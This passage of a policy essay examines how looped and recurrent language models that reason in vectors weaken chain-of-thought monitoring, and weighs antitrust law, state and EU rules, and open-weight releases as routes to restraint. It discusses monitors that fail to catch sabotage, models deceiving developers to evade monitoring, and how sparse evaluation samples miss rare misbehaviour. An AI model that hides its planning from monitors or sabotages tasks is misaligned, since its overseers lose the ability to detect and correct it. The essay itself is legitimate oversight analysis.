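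John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the AI companies have limited their own options by talking about slowing down. He argues that they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. By this reasoning, Hubinger's proposal to require that monitors can catch sabotage is easier to defend than a ban on a design, because it leaves each company free to choose how to meet the requirement.

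A European case is closer to a pact on technology than the engineers' case is. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers would be helped by the fact that the technology they were holding back might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers' technology would have protected it. But the developers would still have to explain why competitors should privately decide how good their technology will be.

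Fear of a lawsuit can deter a company even when it expects to win. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. If a pact raised the price of a $20 monthly subscription by 2%, or 40 cents, 10 million subscribers would together lose $48 million a year. The companies could then owe $144 million for each year of the pact, plus legal fees.

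### The September pacing plan and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a much broader form of joint restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work to prevent harm can keep up. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

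His plan has three steps. AI companies would first admit permanent outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses and perhaps ending with a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

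The antitrust problem arises at the second step. According to Holland & Knight, companies could agree that a model with a specified dangerous ability must pass certain alignment tests before they develop it further. They could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on latent reasoning would most naturally count as a limit on the structure of training runs, because a fully recurrent model has to learn to reason in vectors during training.

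Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman was right about the first step, admitting evaluators, because a company can do that without its rivals' consent. But starting work on a shared limit on model design without legal protection would be risky.

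Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the antitrust lawsuit over the slowdown on behalf of a proposed national class of subscribers. They claim that Amodei's essay and the supportive replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day were part of an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

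The case looks weak on the public facts. The executives agreed that the industry should slow down, but they didn't publicly agree on how much or by what means. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors to get a conspiracy claim past the first stage. But the complaint shows how easily a public exchange between rivals can lead to a lawsuit. If one company after another publicly accepted a specific limit on recurrence, plaintiffs would have much better evidence.

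The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own progress, so separate promises are the safest form of restraint. A conditional promise is riskier because if a developer announces that it will avoid full recurrence as long as its rivals do, and they reply with the same promise, a plaintiff can call the exchange an offer and several acceptances. The developer could reduce this risk by deciding alone and making its promise depend on a published fact, such as an outside evaluator's finding that a rival's model exceeds a stated opaque serial depth. It would then need no reply from its rivals, but its lawyers would still worry about how a court might interpret the announcement.

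Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that help prevent cheating on a pause are also evidence that an agreement exists, so they make the pause more effective but harder to defend legally. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. If the scheme were applied to monitorability, several companies would have to pause when one company's monitors failed on its new architecture. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each company signed only with a shared auditor and not with the other companies, but one company's test result would still limit what another could sell.

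### Ways to make joint restraint legal

Congress wrote the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage competitors to pool some of their research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the subscription example, that would reduce annual damages from $144 million to $48 million.

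Developers could use the act to study chain-of-thought monitors together or to develop a shared method of calculating depth. It wouldn't protect a promise to avoid recurrence, though, because its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information they have contributed.

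A standards body would let more people take part in the decision. An antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that such a body could address safety concerns under existing law. Congress extended some of the research act's protections to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that participate in them. A body that included independent researchers, customers and small developers would still be less vulnerable to an antitrust challenge than a private meeting of market leaders.

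The risk would also depend on what the body standardised. A common way of measuring opaque serial depth would help customers compare models and wouldn't exclude any product. A maximum depth could exclude models that use loops, and their developers might claim that rivals had written the standard to shut them out. A similar claim succeeded in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), where the Supreme Court held that a steel-conduit producer could be liable to a maker of plastic electrical conduit after steel companies packed a standards meeting to keep plastic out of an electrical code.

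Guidance from the antitrust agencies could also clarify what is allowed. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and had issued no replacement by July. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, urged them in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to create safe harbours, conditions under which a collaboration would escape challenge. Another group, ICLE, proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. That threshold would do little to protect a pact on latent reasoning, which would need to cover most of the frontier market to be worthwhile.

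Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier AI company with a concern could have a meeting. He also referred to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said competitors could usually share technical information about cyber threats (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). On the same basis, developers could plausibly compare cases in which models had evaded their monitors. The statement is less useful for an agreement on design, because it covers sharing information about threats, not limiting products.

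Developers could describe a proposed pact to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the pact. A favourable letter might persuade a court, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Most of the Chamber's experts still preferred this kind of guidance to a new exemption. One objected to officials weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that the engineers' case may rule this out and that officials would soon be weighing other social goals too.

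Lawyers disagree about how much protection companies need. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of joint tests and incident reports. Felstead's concerns apply mainly to promises about what companies will not build or release.

Besides seeking guidance, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises the same concern as David Sacks about rules that only large companies can afford.

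This objection is weaker against a narrow exemption for a ban on full recurrence. A new company can leave full recurrence out of its models without spending anything, but it might struggle to pay for permanent evaluators. A ban on limited looping would be harder to defend, because companies with little hardware may benefit most from getting more performance out of a smaller model.

An exemption would make a pact legal, but the companies would still have to write and enforce it themselves, and any of them could decline to join. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress instead required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules, and even the subscribers suing them say they don't object to that.

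| Arrangement | Main antitrust risk | How it would bind developers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate promises | Low, if each developer decides alone | Through its own policies and any laws against breaking them |
| Contracts with a shared auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test can limit another's output | Through each company's contract |
| Pact among developers | High, with a chance of per se treatment | Through the pact, though courts won't enforce an illegal one |
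| Pact under a statutory exemption | Low within the terms of the exemption | Through the pact |
| Limit set by law | Low | Through a regulator or the courts |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from the six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. According to a summary in National Law Review, it describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls. An independent board committee should receive both sets of findings and make sure that managers act on them.

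The signatories single out cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. As National Law Review describes them, none of the four layers concerns how a model is built. A company could train a fully recurrent model and still have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

The auditor might nonetheless raise the issue, because the accord calls for checking whether a company's monitoring and detection methods work as intended. If a company's main safeguard was a monitor that read the chain of thought, a competent auditor would have to report that it didn't work on a model with no chain of thought. But the accord doesn't set standards for auditors, specify how boards should respond to a bad report, or require companies to publish the results, so the public might never learn what the auditor found. The company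 would also choose and pay its own auditor.

A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticises the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that companies "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody can prove a breach. They used the firmer word "will" only for the regular meetings. The agreements the official's team negotiated with companies had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord names no agency to supervise it and no penalty for ignoring it, though its signatories suggest that lawmakers might eventually turn the steps into law.

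### Whether anyone could enforce a broken promise

The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. The accord contains little that could support such a case, because a customer can't easily claim to have been misled by a company's belief about what the industry should do.

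A company's own statements could give the FTC a stronger case. If a developer advertised that all its agents planned in readable text, and then secretly sold one that planned in vectors, businesses that had let the agent into their systems could reasonably say they had been deceived. A false figure for opaque serial depth might also be deceptive if customers relied on it. OpenAI's promise to accept no further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" would be harder to enforce, because nobody outside the company knows the limit.

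Deception law also does little to stop a company from openly changing its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, and a developer could drop a promise about latent reasoning in the same way before releasing a recurrent model. Customers who bought the model after that would know what they were getting, so the law would discourage a secret breach more than an open withdrawal. In a first deception case, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and large fines generally become available only if the company breaks that order.

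Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer can give its own promise some legal force without making an agreement with anyone. The Act requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, so a developer that wrote a depth limit into its framework would have a legal duty to respect it. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish any important change and explain the reasons within 30 days.

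The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer. If looping cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 15%, the company would save $150 million, which is 150 times the maximum fine for a single violation. The law would probably affect the company mainly by forcing it to explain itself publicly and by giving the state's attorney general a reason to investigate.

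### What state laws would reveal about a new architecture

California also requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it produces. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to describe the architecture or say how many times the data pass through each layer. A switch to latent reasoning would appear only if the developer considered it relevant to catastrophic risk, and the developer could remove trade secrets from the published version.

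The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. This requirement could apply to a recurrent model before customers have access to it, which is important if a company first uses the model to automate its own research. However, the state receives only the developer's assessment of the risks and doesn't see the model's design.

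A developer must report to the state within 15 days if its model deceives it to get around monitoring, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This rule is directly relevant to the danger of latent reasoning, but developers can only report deception they notice, and they might not notice deception that a model plans in vectors. The law also protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, and they may be the most likely source of information about a hidden change of architecture.

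New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision could have let the state stop a particular model because of its design, but the governor and lawmakers replaced it with an approach closer to California's. The final law mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage the risk.

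### The EU code and the Commission's powers

The European Union requires more technical information than the US states do, though most of it goes to officials, not the public. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, and provide it on request to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm.

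The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives these companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure. Signatories must take appropriate measures but don't have to choose that one, so the code doesn't impose a general duty to keep reasoning readable.

Signatories also have to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market. The report includes a high-level description of the model's architecture and explains how the model differs from others the company offers. An honest report on a company's first looped or fully recurrent model should therefore mention the change. But the description only has to be high-level, so a company might disclose that it used recurrence without saying how much depth this added.

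Each report also has to contain five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, as TNW explains. If a model's reasoning no longer appears as text, the samples show only the question and the answer. Five samples are also too few to reveal rare misbehaviour. If a model sabotages 1% of its tasks, the chance that at least one instance appears in a random set of five is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

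The samples are more useful for checking whether a test was realistic and whether its scoring made sense. To judge the effect of a new architecture, officials would need to run their own tests or see much more of the company's evidence.

OpenAI has signed the full code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. A company that doesn't sign isn't bound by the code's specific commitments, including the Model Report in the form the code requires, but the AI Act still applies to it. It has to show the Commission that it meets its legal duties by other adequate means. It may also face more requests for information, because officials can't assume that it follows the code's procedures.

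Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary through access to its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is far more likely than California's penalty to exceed the savings from looping.

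The European Commission could stop the sale of a particular recurrent model, although the AI Act doesn't ban recurrence. It would need evidence about that model's risks, which takes time to gather. A company could also train the model and use it for its own research before offering anything in Europe. The rules apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they give the Commission little control before a model is released, when a promise not to train a fully recurrent model would be most useful.

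### Giving a government power to stop a model

Amodei has asked for stronger government powers in the United States. In June 2026 he argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for risks including loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and the general pace of progress.

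The proposed power to block a model is the part most relevant to latent reasoning. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei, developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. If the government found the risk unacceptable, it could block training, internal use or release after a defined procedure. These rules would apply to a fully recurrent model much earlier than the EU's do.

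The speed limit proposed by Amodei addresses a different danger. It would prevent advanced models from autonomously improving their own abilities for 60 to 90 days, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, which cites Politico. Human researchers could still add loops to a model during that time, and the delay by itself wouldn't make the model's reasoning easier to read. But it would give evaluators more time to discover that an AI system had designed a successor they couldn't monitor.

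A general power to block dangerous models would cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. But to use it against latent reasoning, officials would have to decide how much loss of monitorability was unacceptable, perhaps while a developer with a finished design pressed them for a quick answer. A law could instead set a maximum depth in advance. If that limit were twice the depth of today's deepest model, however, conventional scaling would reach it in about three and a half years, even without loops. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the limit or eventually forbid ordinary models.

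Full recurrence is easier to define in law because the definition needs no numerical threshold. Lawmakers could forbid designs whose opaque serial depth keeps growing as the model reasons for longer. This would ban fully recurrent models and looped models whose passes share a cache, but allow ordinary transformers of any size and looped models with a fixed depth. The law would also need criteria for what counts as readable text, like those in Redwood Research's version of the opaque serial depth measure.

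The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Unless he changes his mind, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

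## Published methods and open-weight models

Neither a US law against full recurrence nor a pact among American companies would stop a developer in Beijing, or a programmer who downloads a finished model and changes it. Developers outside an agreement can copy the technique from published papers and code. If one of them sells a strong latent-reasoning model cheaply, the companies that abstain lose more business. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), nobody can recall them or monitor everything people do with them.

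### From research paper to flagship

Huginn, a research model that uses latent reasoning, appeared in February 2025. Its developers trained it with 4,096 processors on the Frontier supercomputer, according to The Decoder's *Huginn*. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a flagship model that uses the same technique, 21 months later, in November 2026.

Public code makes copying easier. *LoopLM*, a project on GitHub, reimplements Ouro's design from the paper, including the normalisation that keeps repeated passes stable and the gate that lets the model stop looping early. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, 2026) comes with public code for training a looped model on many tokens at once from correct written solutions. This method could help with the shortage of training examples for reasoning in vectors.

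Still, a copied technique may not help the person who copies it. In October 2026 the Lithuanian company Digisensus tried a published recipe for adding loops to a finished model without any retraining. The recipe runs a group of neighbouring layers K times and moves the model's internal state only part of the way on each pass:

new x = x + (1/K) × (g(x) − x)

Here x is the vector and g(x) is the group of layers' output for x. The small steps matter because simply repeating the layers tends to disrupt the later ones. The recipe's inventors had reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points on an exam benchmark for a model with 4 billion parameters, and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes tests of dozens of settings on two larger Qwen models, and none of the settings improved the score beyond noise. The tests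 used multiple-choice questions with written reasoning switched off, so they provide little evidence about long problems. Z.ai did report gains, but it had done about 10% more training.

Papers and code save a rival the work of designing a looped model, but only published weights also save the cost of training one.

### Which latent-reasoning models anyone can download

Until the autumn of 2026, public looped models were small. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) puts the ones research groups had released at 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Two releases in November were larger.

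| Model | Release | Parameters | What repeats | Weights by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | February 2025 | 3.5 billion | 4 of 8 layers, up to 64 passes | Public |
| Ouro | October 2025 | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | All layers, four passes | Public |
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | July 2026 | About 3 billion | All 22 layers, two passes | Public |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4 billion | 12 of 24 layers, three passes | Public |
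| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | 750 billion | 28 layers, two passes | Promised |

All of these models loop within a token, and none is fully recurrent. Raschka calls Nanbeige 4.2 the first notable open-weight model he knows of to use the approach. Its developers settled on two passes because additional passes barely helped and made training much slower.

Inkling 2 Mini comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by former OpenAI employees. John Schulman endorsed the 2025 joint paper on monitorability while he was at the company, so support for that paper evidently didn't rule out looping. A converted copy of the weights, Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including for profit.

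Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) has a section on how the model's loops affect monitorability, and *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, summarises the results. The company built a research version with an adjustable number of passes. Going from one pass to three raised the length of task it could do without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. Its chains of thought got shorter but, in the company's judgement, stayed readable, and tests for hidden harmful behaviour showed no clear decline. No independent group has confirmed these results.

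If the research version has the same layout as the released model, three passes doubled its effective depth from 24 to 48 layers. The rough relationship between layers and unwritten reasoning that critics applied to Astra would predict a sixfold rise from that doubling. The rise was only 2.3-fold, which supports the guess that a repeated layer adds less than a new one. More worryingly, in a test of consecutive logical steps, the model kept improving up to ten passes although it had trained with at most five. A user who can edit an open model's code could also try adding passes, though a model trained with a fixed number may gain nothing from extra ones.

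GLM is the only leading open-weight family known to use loops. Nothing public indicates that the released models of DeepSeek, Kimi, MiMo or Mistral do. Qwen's recent models use another kind of recurrence. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers keep a memory that they update with each token. Each layer passes this memory only to itself, never from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The updates are also linear, so a shallow circuit can combine them in pairs, as it would to add a long list of numbers. They therefore add far less opaque serial depth than full recurrence would.

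Z.ai has yet to publish GLM-5.4's weights, though it opened the model to outside software through its API on 2 December, as IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reports. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's plan to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Z.ai says that its next model will be much larger, with more computing depth as well as more parameters, according to Inc. Russia. It is also looking at giving hard problems more loops than easy ones, which would make the average number of loops a poor guide to how much hidden reasoning the model can do on hard problems.

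### How long closed developers could hold out

Suppose that the leading closed developers agree to forgo latent reasoning and the open-weight developers don't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The coalition can stay ahead as long as forgoing latent reasoning costs it less than that lead. If computing budgets double every six months, as before, a four-month lead can absorb a handicap of

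2^(4/6) ≈ 1.6

or about 60% more computation. The table applies the same arithmetic to the estimates of the monitorability tax, and adds a two-month lead for comparison.

| Computation needed without latent reasoning | Delay | With a four-month lead | With a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | 2.3 months | 1.7 months ahead | 0.3 months behind |
| 3 times as much | 9.5 months | 5.5 months behind | 7.5 months behind |
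| 10 times as much | 20 months | 16 months behind | 18 months behind |

At today's estimates for limited looping, the coalition would keep part of its lead. It would soon lose that lead to a rival that gained a threefold advantage from full recurrence. The calculation favors the rival because it assumes that open-weight developers get the whole benefit at once.

Four months may already be too long an estimate of closed developers' lead. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) reports that it scored 55 on an index of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out seven weeks earlier, scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 58. One index can be misleading, and closed developers use new models internally before selling them, so their true lead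 is probably longer. But I wouldn't plan an agreement around a lead of more than a few months.

K3.1 Pro also costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and there is no sign that it uses loops. Closed developers therefore face heavy price competition from open models with or without latent reasoning. GLM-5.4, which is looped, adds a little to that competition. Z.ai kept the previous model's price of 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens. Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 needs 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, which would reduce a customer's bill for reasoning by about as much. A competitor could match that discount without changing its architecture.

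A lagging rival may also weaken an agreement less than the table suggests. Members can watch how much the open models gain from latent reasoning and keep a conditional promise until the gain is large. With a lead of a few months, they have some time to respond by adding limited loops, but probably not full recurrence, which nobody knows how to add quickly.

Models behind the frontier can still be harmful. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involved breaking into software, and the model gained full control in 4% of trials. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%, and the earlier models GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. If one uncontrolled model could do most of the harm, restraint by the leading developers only delays when someone else builds such a model.

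### Copies that nobody can recall or monitor

OpenAI can withdraw Astra, change its loop count or read its chains of thought, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Thinking Machines Lab can do none of this with a downloaded copy of Inkling 2 Mini. The weights take up about 20 gigabytes, and the company showed the model building a working flight simulator on a laptop with no internet connection. If the company found that the loops helped the model hide sabotage, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but the old copies would keep working.

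Few people own hardware that can run the largest models, such as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, about 75 times as much as Inkling. Most users therefore depend on a hosting company, which can monitor them. This opportunity for monitoring may not last long at any given level of ability, because smaller models can catch up quickly. In August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2's release, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 came within one point of it on the Artificial Analysis index at about a twenty-eighth of its size.

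### What public models give researchers

Much of the evidence about latent reasoning exists because developers published small models. Wang and colleagues could double Ouro's loops and measure the effect on monitorability only because ByteDance had released the weights. The public weights also let outsiders test a claim by Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, that its latent reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers more faithfully than an ordinary model's reasoning does. Outsiders have no way to test such a claim on Astra.

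*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* tracks the internal states of eight looped models from pass to pass, which its introduction describes as largely unexplored. Such work might produce a monitor that reads the loops directly. Huginn is promising for this because its developers randomly varied the number of passes during training. The model had to be ready to produce a token after almost any pass, so its intermediate states should be fairly easy to turn into words. But a monitor would get only one word at a time, and a series of half-formed guesses is much less informative than a written argument.

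Open-weight developers also show the public more of their models' written reasoning than OpenAI does. DeepSeek voluntarily worked to keep R1's chain of thought readable. When Willison tried Hy4, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent, he could read its full reasoning and noticed that it used slightly clipped English. Developers can publish weights and still keep reasoning legible, so an agreement that treated every open-weight developer as an opponent would lose potential members.

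These benefits come mainly from small models. A researcher can learn a lot about loops from a model with 3 billion parameters, and the risk of releasing one is low. Publishing a looped model with 750 billion parameters has to be justified by other benefits, such as competition or users' independence from a few suppliers.

### Did the Astra story spread the technique?

Joshua Achiam's warning that disclosure spreads frontier methods was about news reports, such as The Information's story about Astra. He neither confirmed nor denied the story, but he wanted intense private debate before any such disclosure.

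The timing gives his argument some support. Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai both released looped models within 12 weeks of the article. Z.ai could conceivably have decided on loops after reading it, since it adapted a model it had already trained. But the Huginn and Ouro papers had been public for a long time by then, and Nanbeige's looped model came out in July. Rivals learned almost nothing from the article about how to build a looped model, but they did learn that a leading developer had apparently found loops worth using in its flagship, which makes an expensive experiment look less risky.

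The article gave the public information it needed. OpenAI had published Astra's monitorability scores itself, but without the article outsiders would have had little reason to ask how deep the model was. The article led OpenAI to disclose a depth figure and prompted calls for a commitment across companies. I think those benefits justified a modest push towards a technique that anyone could already read about. The balance would be different if a journalist obtained a working method for training fully recurrent models, because the method itself would be scarce and dangerous.

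Leaks are a poor way to oversee model architecture. The policy writer Dean Ball compared the online argument about Astra to a social media fight over the finances of a listed company that should have audited accounts. If independent experts could inspect designs in confidence, reporters would have less to uncover, and Achiam's concern about diffusion would be much weaker.

### What it would take to include Chinese developers

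An agreement without China would exclude most of the leading open-weight families. Chinese companies would have to see a benefit in joining, and they couldn't already be in breach of the terms. A ban on looping would require Z.ai to withdraw its flagship, while a ban on full recurrence would require no changes from it today. A limit on depth would fall between the two, and negotiators would need to set it before Z.ai finishes the deeper model it has planned.

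Anyone can count the layers and loops in a published model, so Chinese open-weight releases are easier to check than Astra. Chinese companies could reasonably refuse to join an agreement unless American ones let someone inspect their closed designs. Both sides would also need access to unreleased models, since checking published weights wouldn't expose a fully recurrent prototype that a company is using internally.

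The Chinese government's attitude also matters. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May 2026 but released those of Qwen 3.8 Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Willison cites analyst Ben Thompson's theory that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the change. If Thompson is right, Chinese companies would find it hard to promise not to publish weights, but they could still promise not to build fully recurrent models. Chip shortages discourage that second promise by making any design that saves computing power more attractive.

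In an opinion piece in Business Day, a South African newspaper, the philosopher Galetti connected hidden reasoning to the talks between the two governments in September 2026. He expects American officials to hear that loops improve models without more data centres and help the United States stay ahead of China. He reports that neither government had trusted the other to keep to a framework, but argues that both would lose from an uncontrollable model. That shared interest is real, but it doesn't by itself give either side a way to know whether the other is cheating.

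Latent reasoning doesn't seem to have been a topic of the summit talks between Trump and Xi. Afterward, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). The announcement didn't cover how developers build models. The subject could still come up through the incident channel. If one country's agents attacked the other's computers, investigators on both sides would want to know whether anyone could read what the agents had been planning.

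### Remedies for developers outside an agreement

A norm against publishing would come too late for limited looping. It could still help with full recurrence, which still lacks a way to train large models. Researchers could agree to publish what they learn about monitoring fully recurrent models and to withhold any training method that works at scale. But one dissenting laboratory can defeat the norm with one paper. The norm would also restrict universities most, because the large closed developers already keep their methods secret.

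Conditions on release have a better record. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks for additional safety evaluation, as TechNode (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Z.ai published the weights three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Two weeks is short, and Z.ai alone decided when the model was ready. But the company accepted a delay because of a specific danger, and it could add a monitorability test to the same process. The testers should run a looped model at more passes than its default, because users will be able to change the setting. The test has to come before release because the developer can't act on the result afterwards.

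Governments could also regulate companies that host large models, for example by requiring them to monitor agents' reasoning or refuse to run fully recurrent models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 shows that a developer can set terms specifically for these companies. Any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot wrote the clause for commercial reasons, but a similar one could require monitoring. Seven hosting providers on one marketplace offered K3 on the day its weights came out, so a rule that covered only one or two countries would leave plenty of other hosts available.

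Modified versions of open-weight models further complicate hosting rules. Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company, began offering GLM-5.4 through its own service on 2 December. It also compresses and retrains GLM models and distributes the results as its Quasar family, under its own licence where the original licence allows. A hosting rule would have to cover such derivatives by capability and depth, not by name, and it would not affect models small enough to run on a laptop. Multiverse says it evaluates each model's security before deployment and adapts the model to EU law, so companies like it could become useful places to check for latent reasoning.

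The most workable remedy is a narrow agreement that bans only full recurrence, and only in the most capable models. Researchers could still work on Huginn, Ouro and their successors, and perhaps a dozen companies would need to sign. Which companies those are would depend on how the agreement defines "most capable". Redwood Research's disclosure proposal covers models at least as good as the best public ones of six months earlier. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so that threshold would include the leading Chinese developers. A three-month threshold would exclude most of them on Epoch AI's estimate, though not Moonshot if K3.1 Pro's score is a fair guide. The six-month threshold is harder to negotiate, but if the agreement exempted the closest competitors, its members would have a reason to leave as soon as one of those competitors made full recurrence work.
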